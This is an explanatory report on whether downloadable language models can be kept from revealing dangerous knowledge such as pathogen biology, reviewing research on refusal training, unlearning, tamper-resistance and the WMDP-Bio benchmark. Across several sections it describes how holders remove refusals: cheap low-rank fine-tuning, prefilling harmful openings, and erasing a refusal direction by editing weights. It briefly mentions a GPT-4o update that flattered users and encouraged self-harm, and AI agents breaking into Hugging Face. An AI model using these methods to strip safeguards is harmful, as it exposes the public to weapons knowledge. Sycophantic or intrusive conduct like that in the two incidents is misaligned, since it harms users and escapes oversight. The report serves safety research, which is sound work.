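# Whether a downloadable language model that has learned dangerous knowledge can be made to keep it secret

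## What a downloaded model contains and what its holder can do with it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet. Other developers, such as the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Both kinds learn from enormous collections of text, some of it about dangerous subjects such as the biology of pathogens. A developer who wants to publish a model therefore has to ask whether any method will stop it from giving such knowledge to someone who has the whole model on their own computer.

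### What is in the file

The download is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. A model has layers of simple processing units, and each layer passes its results to the next. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, to make that mistake less likely. Nobody sets the weights by hand or labels them, but together they determine everything the model computes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

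Most of the learning happens in the first phase, pre-training. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to refuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase, and that developers find it hard to remove later.

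A second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. This phase includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Refusal training involves much less training than pre-training, and it starts from weights that already contain what the model learned in pre-training.

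Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure the developer used (showing the model an example, measuring the error, and slightly adjusting the weights), and it works the same way whoever runs it.

It has also become cheap, largely because of a shortcut, low-rank fine-tuning. The weights in one part of a layer form a grid, *W*. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in the grid. The low-rank method leaves *W* alone and learns two thin strips of numbers, *B* and *A*, whose product serves as a correction:

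*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If the grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. Two strips, each 10 numbers wide, contain 2 × 1,000 × 10 = 20,000 numbers, or 2% of that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, describes an early case in which researchers retrained a model with 70 billion weights this way for under $200 of computing. So people can change a model they could never have afforded to make.

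In this report, a "holder" is anyone who has a copy of the weights and can modify it without supervision. A holder can also read the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes as text passes through its layers, and can overwrite them partway through and let the computation continue. Unlike the weights, activations change with each input. A customer of a hosted model ordinarily sees only the finished text. "Tampering" means changing either the weights or the activations to undo a safeguard.

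### What it means for a model to know something

A language model's knowledge shows up as an ability to answer. For example, a model knows Angela Merkel's mother tongue if it continues the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The model has no table of facts from which a developer could delete a row, so the question is what in the weights supports this ability.

In the usual account, one component of each layer does most of the recalling of facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this component to a switchboard. Its weights connect internal patterns, so that when the patterns for "Michael" and "Jordan" are both active, the component adds stored information about the person. The same weights do this for many facts, which is one reason to expect that removing a single fact without affecting related ones will be difficult.

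In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested how many layers a model needs to retrieve a single fact. They gave a model the Merkel sentence, and separately the same sentence about Bill Gates, whose correct answer is "English". Then they reran the Merkel sentence while overwriting the activations at some layers with those from the Gates run. If the model still answered "German", it did not need Merkel's data at those layers; if it switched to "English", it needed at least some of that data. In their worked example, they kept Merkel's activations at layer 4 and next at layer 8, and could overwrite those at the layers in between.

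In tests of two open-weight models on a varied set of facts, recalling most facts required several layers, which were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one backup route, a different set of layers deeper in the model that could produce the same answer. The tests used small models and one-word answers, so they do not establish how a large model stores a body of technical knowledge. Still, a developer who blocks the usual route to a fact has little assurance that no other exists.

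Some evidence points the other way. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a search for individual units tied to one person or place. Suppressing such units made a model lose its recall of that one entity, and switching on a single unit was often enough to make it recall the right facts. The effect was clearest in one model and weaker in the other six. The two findings can both hold, because the units look like access points. A model might reach its knowledge of a subject through a few units but store that knowledge across many others. Suppressing the access units would then look, from outside, the same as erasing the knowledge.

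### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can use filters to block certain requests before they reach the model and certain answers before they reach the user. It can also monitor accounts and close them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case involving possible support for biological weapons development, in which Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models. A provider can also fix a weakness after somebody finds it, or withdraw the model.

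Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to enforce filters, monitor use or recall the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer can ship filters with the weights, but a holder can run the model without them. No central record exists of who uses the model or for what. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show why recall matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no way to reverse the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. A developer can slow a model's spread by no longer offering the download, as AISI's *Managing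 risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out, but existing copies still work.

Some holders lack the hardware to run a large model. The file for Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up for serving it uses 64 or more specialised chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which describes the model as open but not runnable by most of its holders. This protection is weak, because a determined holder can rent the chips, and smaller open-weight models fit on a single chip, though they score noticeably lower.

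Releasing weights also has benefits. A company can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own work and rely on it not to change. Safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI agents because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the investigation as an attack. If a model had a reliable safeguard built in, developers could keep these benefits with much less risk.

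### Suppression and removal

Without filters and account checks, a developer can work only on the model itself, at three points. Refusal training targets what the model outputs. Unlearning and tamper-resistance training target what the weights enable the model to do. Unlearning aims to delete particular knowledge from a model that already has it, while tamper-resistance training aims to increase the effort needed to make a safeguard fail. Data filtering limits what the model learns in the first place, by leaving documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates data filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to strip out.

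Comparing these methods requires distinguishing between hiding an ability and removing it. Suppose a developer wants a model that speaks good Italian to lose the language, and trains it further until it answers every Italian question with an apology in English. A holder then fine-tunes it on a few pages of Italian, and it becomes fluent again, even using words that were not in those pages. The holder cannot have taught it those words, so the weights must have supported them all along. The developer's training is an example of suppression, a change that stops a model from showing a capability its weights still support.

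A capability has been removed from a model if restoring it takes about as much work as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. In the Italian case, the holder would need the grammar, the vocabulary and roughly the computing time needed to teach Italian to a model that had never learned it.

Someone with enough text and computing power can nearly always restore a model's lost knowledge through fine-tuning, which is called relearning. The definition therefore depends on how much training the treated model needs compared with a fresh one. If a fresh model needs 10,000 training steps to learn a subject and the treated model recovers it in 100, the treatment mostly hid the subject. If the treated model needs 9,000, the treatment mostly removed it. Ordinary questions would not distinguish the two treated models, since both may answer equally badly. A claim of removal means little without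 a fresh model for comparison, but many studies omit one because it is expensive to build.

### WMDP-Bio, the usual test

Researchers cannot responsibly publish a test made of real weapons knowledge, so most use a stand-in. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology (the part called WMDP-Bio), chemistry and cybersecurity, which experts wrote at a cost of over $200,000. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, and the experts removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The idea is that a method that makes a model ignorant of this harmless material would probably also work on the dangerous material.

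Each question has four choices, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%. That floor matters when reading results. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

and a score of 50% means that it knows about a third of the answers, not half.

Even this formula overstates what some models know, because the wrong choices give clues to the right one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. By the formula, someone using this trick who knew no biology would appear to know 28% of the material. Such tricks can also make a successful safeguard look as if it failed. A model with no relevant knowledge left could still score well above 25% if it had learned them, and fine-tuning might teach it the tricks and not the biology.

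To deal with this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also built a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the researchers separately measure the probability it assigns to each answer. Scores on these versions are more trustworthy than scores on the full test, but many papers report only the full test.

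WMDP-Bio tests only whether a model has learned certain facts. Making something dangerous also requires abilities such as interpreting images, using tools and planning over many steps, and O'Brien and colleagues say that the test does not measure biological risk directly. A low score after heavy tampering is decent evidence that a safeguard has kept those facts out of reach, but a high score does not show that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

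### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on how capable downloadable models are. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

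These figures change even when nobody releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and its lag then grew by a day each day. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

The gap can be wider for particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the best open-weight model on cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. That summer, AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months with the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

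Public measurements are scarcer for biology, the subject that matters most here. The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In 2025 several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Downloadable models have since caught up with those systems, at least in general ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, judged GLM-5.2 about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

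## The argument that stored knowledge cannot be reliably withheld

A developer who publishes a model can build a safeguard into the weights, but the safeguard then travels in the same file as the knowledge it protects. Several groups of researchers have concluded that such a safeguard will not hold against a determined holder. Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. The weights that let the model answer a dangerous question are in the file.
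2. The decision to refuse is a further computation, and the weights behind it are in the same file.
3. A holder can alter either set of weights.
4. Altering the decision costs far less than acquiring the knowledge.
5. The developer commits to a safeguard before release, while the holder chooses the attack and its budget afterwards.

If all five claims are true, anyone who has downloaded the model can extract the knowledge for a small fraction of what it would cost to teach it to a model without it.

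### A model with a single gate

A toy model shows why the place of the safeguard matters so much. Suppose the quality of a model's answer to a dangerous question is

answer = gate × knowledge

Here "knowledge" is how good an answer the weights can support, from 0 (useless) to 1 (expert), and it depends on a million weights. "Gate" is one extra number, and the answer's score is the gate times the knowledge. Before any safety work, the gate is 1 and the knowledge is 0.9, so the answer scores 0.9. The developer then sets the gate to 0. The knowledge is still 0.9, but the answer now scores 0 × 0.9 = 0, so anyone who only asks the model questions will think it lacks the knowledge.

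A holder who sets the gate back to 1 gets the full 0.9 again. The holder changes only one of 1,000,001 numbers and needs no knowledge of biology. A gate of 0.01 would be no more secure, since the holder could multiply it by 100 to get back to 1.

Suppose instead that the developer had left the gate alone and wiped the million weights. The answer would again score 0, but changing the gate would not improve it, because 1 × 0 is 0. The holder would have to rebuild the weights.

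Real models have no single weight marked as the gate, and a refusal may depend on a great many weights. This gives the developer only limited protection, because the holder can fine-tune the model on examples of compliant answers, which adjusts whichever weights matter without the holder having to find them. A more promising approach for the developer is to tie the gate to the knowledge, so that any change that opens the gate also damages the knowledge.

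### How well the premises hold up

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that bears on several of the premises. In a hackathon at MIT, 17 participants, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, pretended to be bioterrorists. They asked two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight language model, how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. One was the chat version from its developer, Meta. The other was a version that outside developers had fine-tuned to answer without regard to ethics.

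Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, and the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered everything needed in the one to three hours available, though one came very close.

Gopal and colleagues also trained the altered version on published virology papers, but this made no appreciable difference to its accuracy, so most of its knowledge probably came from Meta's pre-training. They judged that Meta's version had the same capabilities, but that users had to work hard to get around its refusals to reach them. This fits the view that both versions contain the same knowledge and differ in whether they refuse to provide it. That view would not fit a model whose developer had filtered the subject out of the training data, because the premise that the knowledge is in the file would then be false, or at least much weaker.

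Anyone who holds a copy of the model can alter its weights, because they are numbers on that person's own disk. Random changes would wreck the model, so this premise supports the argument only because fine-tuning finds useful changes automatically.

The cost of removing a model's refusals should be compared with the cost of adding the dangerous subject to a model that lacks only that, rather than with the cost of training a model from scratch. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for training Llama-2-70B. Gopal and colleagues estimated that this cost $3 million to $6 million, based on a rental price of about $15 to $25 an hour for a server with eight such chips. The fine-tuning that removed the refusals cost about $200, which is 15,000 to 30,000 times less. But the training bill covered everything the model can do, including grammar, French and programming, and somebody who wanted only the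 dangerous part could start from a model that already had the rest.

The record so far favours the holder, who can attack after the defence is fixed. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. (One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is narrower than it looks.) Inventors can patch weaknesses they find in testing. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports tests against as many as 26 attacks, some added after they broke earlier versions of the method. But inventors cannot patch copies that have already been downloaded.

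If a hypothetical safeguard has a 95% chance of surviving any one attack, and holders of the model try 50 unrelated attacks, it has about an 8% chance of surviving them all (0.95^50). Real attacks resemble one another, so the chance of survival would be higher, but a developer who has tested ten attacks still knows little about how the safeguard would hold up against the other forty.

### The missing comparison with a search engine

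*Propaganda or Science*, a critique of the evidence cited for banning powerful open models, argues that the best of this evidence is statements from Anthropic based on data that nobody outside the company could see, and that the rest is a single experiment without a control group. Gopal and colleagues' hackathon also lacked a control group that used only the web. Its participants could search the web alongside the two models, so the results do not show that the altered model gave anyone an advantage over a search engine.

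Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argued that a model saves a novice the work of finding, combining and understanding scattered sources, and that people attempt more when a task looks easy. They did not claim that the model supplied information nobody could find elsewhere. Their argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about future models that their experiment could not test.

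Later studies included a control group without language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelling work with viruses, some with the internet only and some with leading language models as well. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Models helped much more with tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although the two groups did about equally well on one long-form virology test.

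The laboratory result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, so a repeat of the trial could well show a larger benefit.

These points concern how much harm follows when someone extracts a model's knowledge, and do not affect the argument's five premises. Gopal and colleagues showed convincingly that someone with the model's weights could undo Meta's refusals for $200. Their evidence that doing so in 2023 made anyone more dangerous was much less convincing.

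### Impossible to withhold, or cheap to recover

The premises can support two conclusions. The strong one is that no method could ever keep a published model's knowledge from someone who has downloaded it. The practical one is that people who download a model can undo today's methods with little effort.

Gopal and colleagues expected the release of more capable models to spread dangerous capabilities "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. Their evidence was narrower, because they tested only one safeguard, Meta's safety training. They used its refusals to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards. That is a fair approximation of how such a model would respond to an ordinary user, but it is little evidence of how well a different kind of safeguard would withstand fine-tuning.

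Casper and colleagues are more careful. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". This is surely right, but enough data will teach a capable model almost anything, so the same limit applies to a model that never had the knowledge. The strong conclusion follows only if the fourth premise, that undoing the safeguard takes far less effort than supplying the knowledge, holds for every possible safeguard, including those nobody has invented.

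The nearest thing to a proof is in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), and it covers one family of defences, those that slow fine-tuning down. The more sharply a model's error curves as its weights change, the smaller each step of fine-tuning has to be to avoid overshooting. Rosati and colleagues found a way to rewrite a model's weights that enormously increases this curvature without changing the model's outputs. In the most favourable case they analysed, the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so 10,000 times the curvature means about 100 times the steps.

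Rosati and colleagues then proved a limit on their own method. Someone who has the model and understands the defence well enough can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and the extra size grows only linearly. The proof applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. They conclude that better defences will have to work in some other way. They do not rule out such a defence, and cryptography may offer one by leaving out of the file part of what is needed to use the knowledge.

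So it remains unproven that stored knowledge can never be reliably withheld. The practical conclusion, that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably, has much better support. Rosati and colleagues state that no known method definitively prevents people from retraining open weights for harmful purposes.

### A yardstick for recovery

If the dispute is about cost, it helps to have a common measure:

*R* = (cost of recovering the knowledge from the released model) ÷ (cost of teaching it to a comparable model that never knew)

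"Comparable" means similar in size and general ability, and the costs include documents, expert labour and computing. A ratio near 1 means removal, and a ratio far below 1 means suppression. The idea follows *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which calls removal in this sense the "gold standard".

The figures in this table are invented.

| Released model | Cost of recovery | Cost of teaching a comparable model | *R* |
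|---|---|---|---|
| A: trained to refuse | $200 | $50,000 | 0.004 |
| B: trained to resist tampering | $5,000 | $50,000 | 0.1 |
| C: knowledge mostly removed | $45,000 | $50,000 | 0.9 |
| D: a more capable model, knowledge mostly removed | $1,800 | $2,000 | 0.9 |

Models A, B and C behave as expected, but D does not. Although its developer was as thorough as C's, D learns so quickly that someone who has the model can teach it the missing subject for $1,800, which is less than it costs to break the safeguard on B. *R* therefore measures how well a safeguard works compared with the model not knowing the subject. To judge how safe the model is, one also needs the cost of recovery in dollars.

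Experimental evidence gives reason to take D seriously. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games but gave them no feedback on their predictions whenever a player was in check. When they later switched the feedback on, the models learned to get out of check with less than 1% of the training data that an untrained model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase that contained none of the withheld moves. As a control, they taught the same models an arbitrary rule, made by shuffling the names of the moves. This took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real rule, so the models had evidently learned much of the real rule from the rest of their chess training.

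The better a model had become at predicting the rest of the games, the less data it needed. Marosi and Antal saw a similarly quick recovery when they filtered most of one programming language out of the training text of a model with 7 billion weights. Their percentages compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they are not values of *R*. They describe its denominator, the amount of training needed to teach a capable model something it never knew, and they suggest that this amount will keep falling as models improve. It is hard to say how far this applies to a body of technical knowledge such as virology, which has many more separate facts than the rules about check.

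There is also evidence that facts a model has forgotten can leave traces in its weights. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares facts that a model had once learned with matched facts that it had never seen, keeping the entities, the possible answers and the amount of training the same. In all three runs, the model regained the old facts faster than it learned the new ones.

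Unlearning researchers have used simpler versions of this measure for some time. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes "relearn time", the number of passes through the deleted data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy. Requiring an exact match can distort the result, so a refined version counts the passes needed to come within a chosen margin of the original accuracy.

Relearn time does not compare the treated model with one that never had the knowledge. *UNO* (2025) makes that comparison for image generators. It gives the same 50 updates of relearning to generators that had supposedly unlearned one class of image and to a generator retrained without that class. With handwritten digits, all the treated generators recovered less of the class than the retrained one, as if *R* were above 1, but with celebrity faces they all recovered more. A good result on one set of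 images is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on another. *UNO* made no such comparison on a third, much larger image collection because retraining required too much computation.

Even a careful measurement soon goes out of date, because the fraction's numerator is the cost of the cheapest attack anyone has tried. That cost falls whenever someone with a copy of the model finds a cheaper attack.

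### Making recovery expensive enough

People who build tamper-resistant models reasonably reply that a safeguard can be useful without being impossible to break, just as a safe is useful if opening it takes longer than the burglar has. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume an attacker with limited computing, for instance enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude anyone prepared to spend a significant fraction of the cost of pre-training, since such a person could train their own model without safeguards. Rosati and colleagues also exclude attackers who can afford to train from scratch.

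O'Brien and colleagues make a similar concession about data. They aim for "resistance" rather than "robustness". They do not expect their filtered models to withstand unlimited high-quality training material, but hope to stop people who have little of it. According to Google DeepMind's report, making the knowledge even somewhat harder to recover reduces risk, though the report mainly concerns closed models.

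It is reasonable to exclude attackers who can train their own model, because no safeguard in a published file can stop a government or a large company from doing so. But there is a wide gap between those attackers and one limited to 500 steps of fine-tuning. On Gopal and colleagues' figures, 1% of the lower estimate for training Llama-2-70B is $30,000, enough to pay for the $200 fine-tuning 150 times. Someone with that much money could not come close to training such a model but could afford far more than 500 steps. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether obtaining suitable training data would be a real obstacle.

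Defences are improving, but from a low base. *DETER* (2026) tests suppressing a subject during pre-training instead of afterwards, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in models of up to a billion weights. At every size, restoring the knowledge took more than twice as much fine-tuning as it did with data filtering alone. This is a real advance on filtering, the strongest method available, but raising the cost of an attack from $30 to $30,000 would take about ten doublings.

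How expensive a defence must make an attack also depends on who is attacking. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety" setting, where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security" setting with motivated attackers. A modest increase in cost is clearly useful against accidents, but less useful against motivated attackers, because one who breaks a safeguard can publish the altered model for everyone else to use for free. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of public models deliberately fine-tuned to have no safeguards at about 7,000. A defence must therefore make an attack cost more than the best-funded holder who would share the altered model can spend, even if the typical holder can spend very little.

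## Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

Refusal training is less targeted than closing the toy model's single gate. Nobody chooses which weights it changes, so in principle it could gradually erase the knowledge. Researchers began checking in 2023 whether this happens, starting with models small enough to analyze internally.

### A wrapper around old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models on artificial tasks. One model learned to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* appeared exactly once more often than *a*. The model kept counting *a* and added one instead of learning to count *b*, which gave the right answer on the training strings and the wrong answer on strings without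 that pattern.

They call the added step a "wrapper". It was so small that deleting 5 to 15 of the model's units restored the counting of *a*. If refusal works like this, it is easy to separate from knowledge, because the model still carries out the old computation and only a late step differs. Fine-tuning tends to add a wrapper, but larger adjustments sometimes changed the original computation.

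A second experiment more closely resembled a safeguard. The researchers fine-tuned models that write short children's stories, using several methods, to stop writing plot twists. They then trained them to write twists again, alongside a control model whose original training included no twists.

Before retraining, two of the six treated models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the control. After 30 steps of retraining they had reached 44% and 56%, while the control took 300 steps to reach 44%. If we measure effort in steps, *R*, the yardstick from the previous section, is about 0.1 or less. This figure is rough, because nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples. The other four treated models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before any retraining, so the treatment had not even hidden the ability well.

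### The first few words

Counting letters is very different from refusing to discuss weapons. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied real chat models, including Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2 opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then tested the base model, which gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its replies with a refusal phrase, the harmful share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from its training text how to continue a refusal, so refusal training could succeed by changing little more than the opening words of a reply.

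To find out whether it had, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions word by word through a set of harmful replies. (Strictly, they compared tokens, the pieces of words that a model writes one at a time.) Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) ln [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability that the refusal-trained model gives to *w* as the next word, *q*(*w*) is the probability that the base model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible words. If the two models agree, *D* is 0. Suppose the trained model gives a refusal word a 98% chance of coming first and the base model gives it 10%. If we treat all other words as one alternative, *D* is about 2.2. If the trained model gives a word later in the reply 60% and the base model gives it 50%, *D* is only about 0.02. The measured differences were also large over the first few words and small afterwards.

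The pattern explains why a refusal can look solid and still be thin. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(whole reply) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Refusal training pushes the chance that the model begins a harmful reply (the first factor) towards zero, but leaves the chance that it continues one (the second) fairly high. This is nearly the toy model's product of gate and knowledge. The refusal-trained Llama-2 almost never produced harmful content when it wrote the reply from the beginning, but it did so in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful reply and in 57% when given the first 40.

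Refusals depend heavily on the opening words of a reply, which also helps explain why fine-tuning undoes them so fast. When someone trains a refusing model on compliant answers, its errors are largest on those words, so the first adjustments mostly affect them. In one run, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

To make the safeguard deeper, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to break off and refuse even after a reply had begun badly, which cut the rate of harmful replies from 57% to 4.5%. This version was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. They also designed a fine-tuning method that keeps the probabilities of a reply's opening words close to their original values. After fine-tuning on the same kind of harmful data, the model gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time with this method, compared with 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. A company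 that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could impose this method, but someone who has downloaded the model can choose any method and has no reason to choose this one.

Two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as concentrated in the first few words of a response, and proposes having the model assess each request before deciding how to answer. It cites Qi and colleagues for this description, so it adds little evidence about how the newest models refuse.

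### A direction for refusal

A third line of work looked at activations. At any point in a text, a layer's activations form a long list of numbers, *x*, which one can picture as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is another list, *r*, of the same length. How far the activations lie along the direction is a single number:

*x* · *r* = *x*₁*r*₁ + *x*₂*r*₂ + *x*₃*r*₃ + …

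In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and found that one direction in each model's activations largely controlled refusal. Erasing that direction made the models answer most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

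One likely reason the knowledge survives is that erasing one direction changes very little of the space. If the space has 4,000 dimensions, the other 3,999 stay as they were. Whatever the model uses to recall chemistry or French is therefore almost unaffected, unless it happens to depend on the erased direction. A developer would like it to depend on that direction, but ordinary refusal training doesn't create that dependence.

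Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the weights. The edit required no fine-tuning and no examples of harmful answers, so the person making it need not know anything about the dangerous subject. It was less effective on one family of models, Llama-2, when each request came with Meta's default safety instructions. With those instructions, the edited 70-billion-weight version complied with only 4.4% of harmful requests, against 62.9% without them. But the instructions are text placed ahead of the request, and anyone who holds the model can leave them out.

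Later research has shown that the single-direction account was too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports families of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, any of which can control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, lack of information and the model's inability to do what was asked. The kinds had clearly different directions, but pushing the activations along any of them increased refusals in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly changed how the refusals were worded.

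Erasing a direction that belonged to one kind of refusal often left much of the other refusal behavior intact. Erasing one drawn from all eleven kinds turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The correction matters for understanding how models work, but it gives developers little reassurance, since five dimensions out of thousands is still very little to erase. Joad and colleagues caution that much larger models may have more redundant mechanisms.

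Refusal is separable even from a model's recognition that a request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations for each. They asked models whether various harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

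Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied, but its internal measure of harmfulness barely changed. They suggest using that measure as a built-in detector of dangerous requests. In most of their tests, the detector did about as well as a dedicated safety filter or better. This is promising for a hosted model, but anyone who has downloaded the model can run it and ignore the detector.

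### The same knowledge before and after

These findings concern how refusals work. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what happens to dangerous knowledge when the refusals go. They tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. For each model they estimated

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

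and called the difference between the stripped model and the original the "safety gap". To measure accuracy, they looked at which of the four answers the model considered most probable, which works even if the model would rather refuse. These are the biology results for Llama-3, with refusals removed by fine-tuning. The last column multiplies the reported scores and takes the difference.

| Weights | WMDP-Bio, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Safety gap |
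|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.65 |

The most direct evidence is in the second column, where the knowledge score hardly changes at any size. The model that refused 97% of dangerous requests had about the same knowledge as the model that answered 80% of them, so Meta's refusal training was suppression in the sense used earlier.

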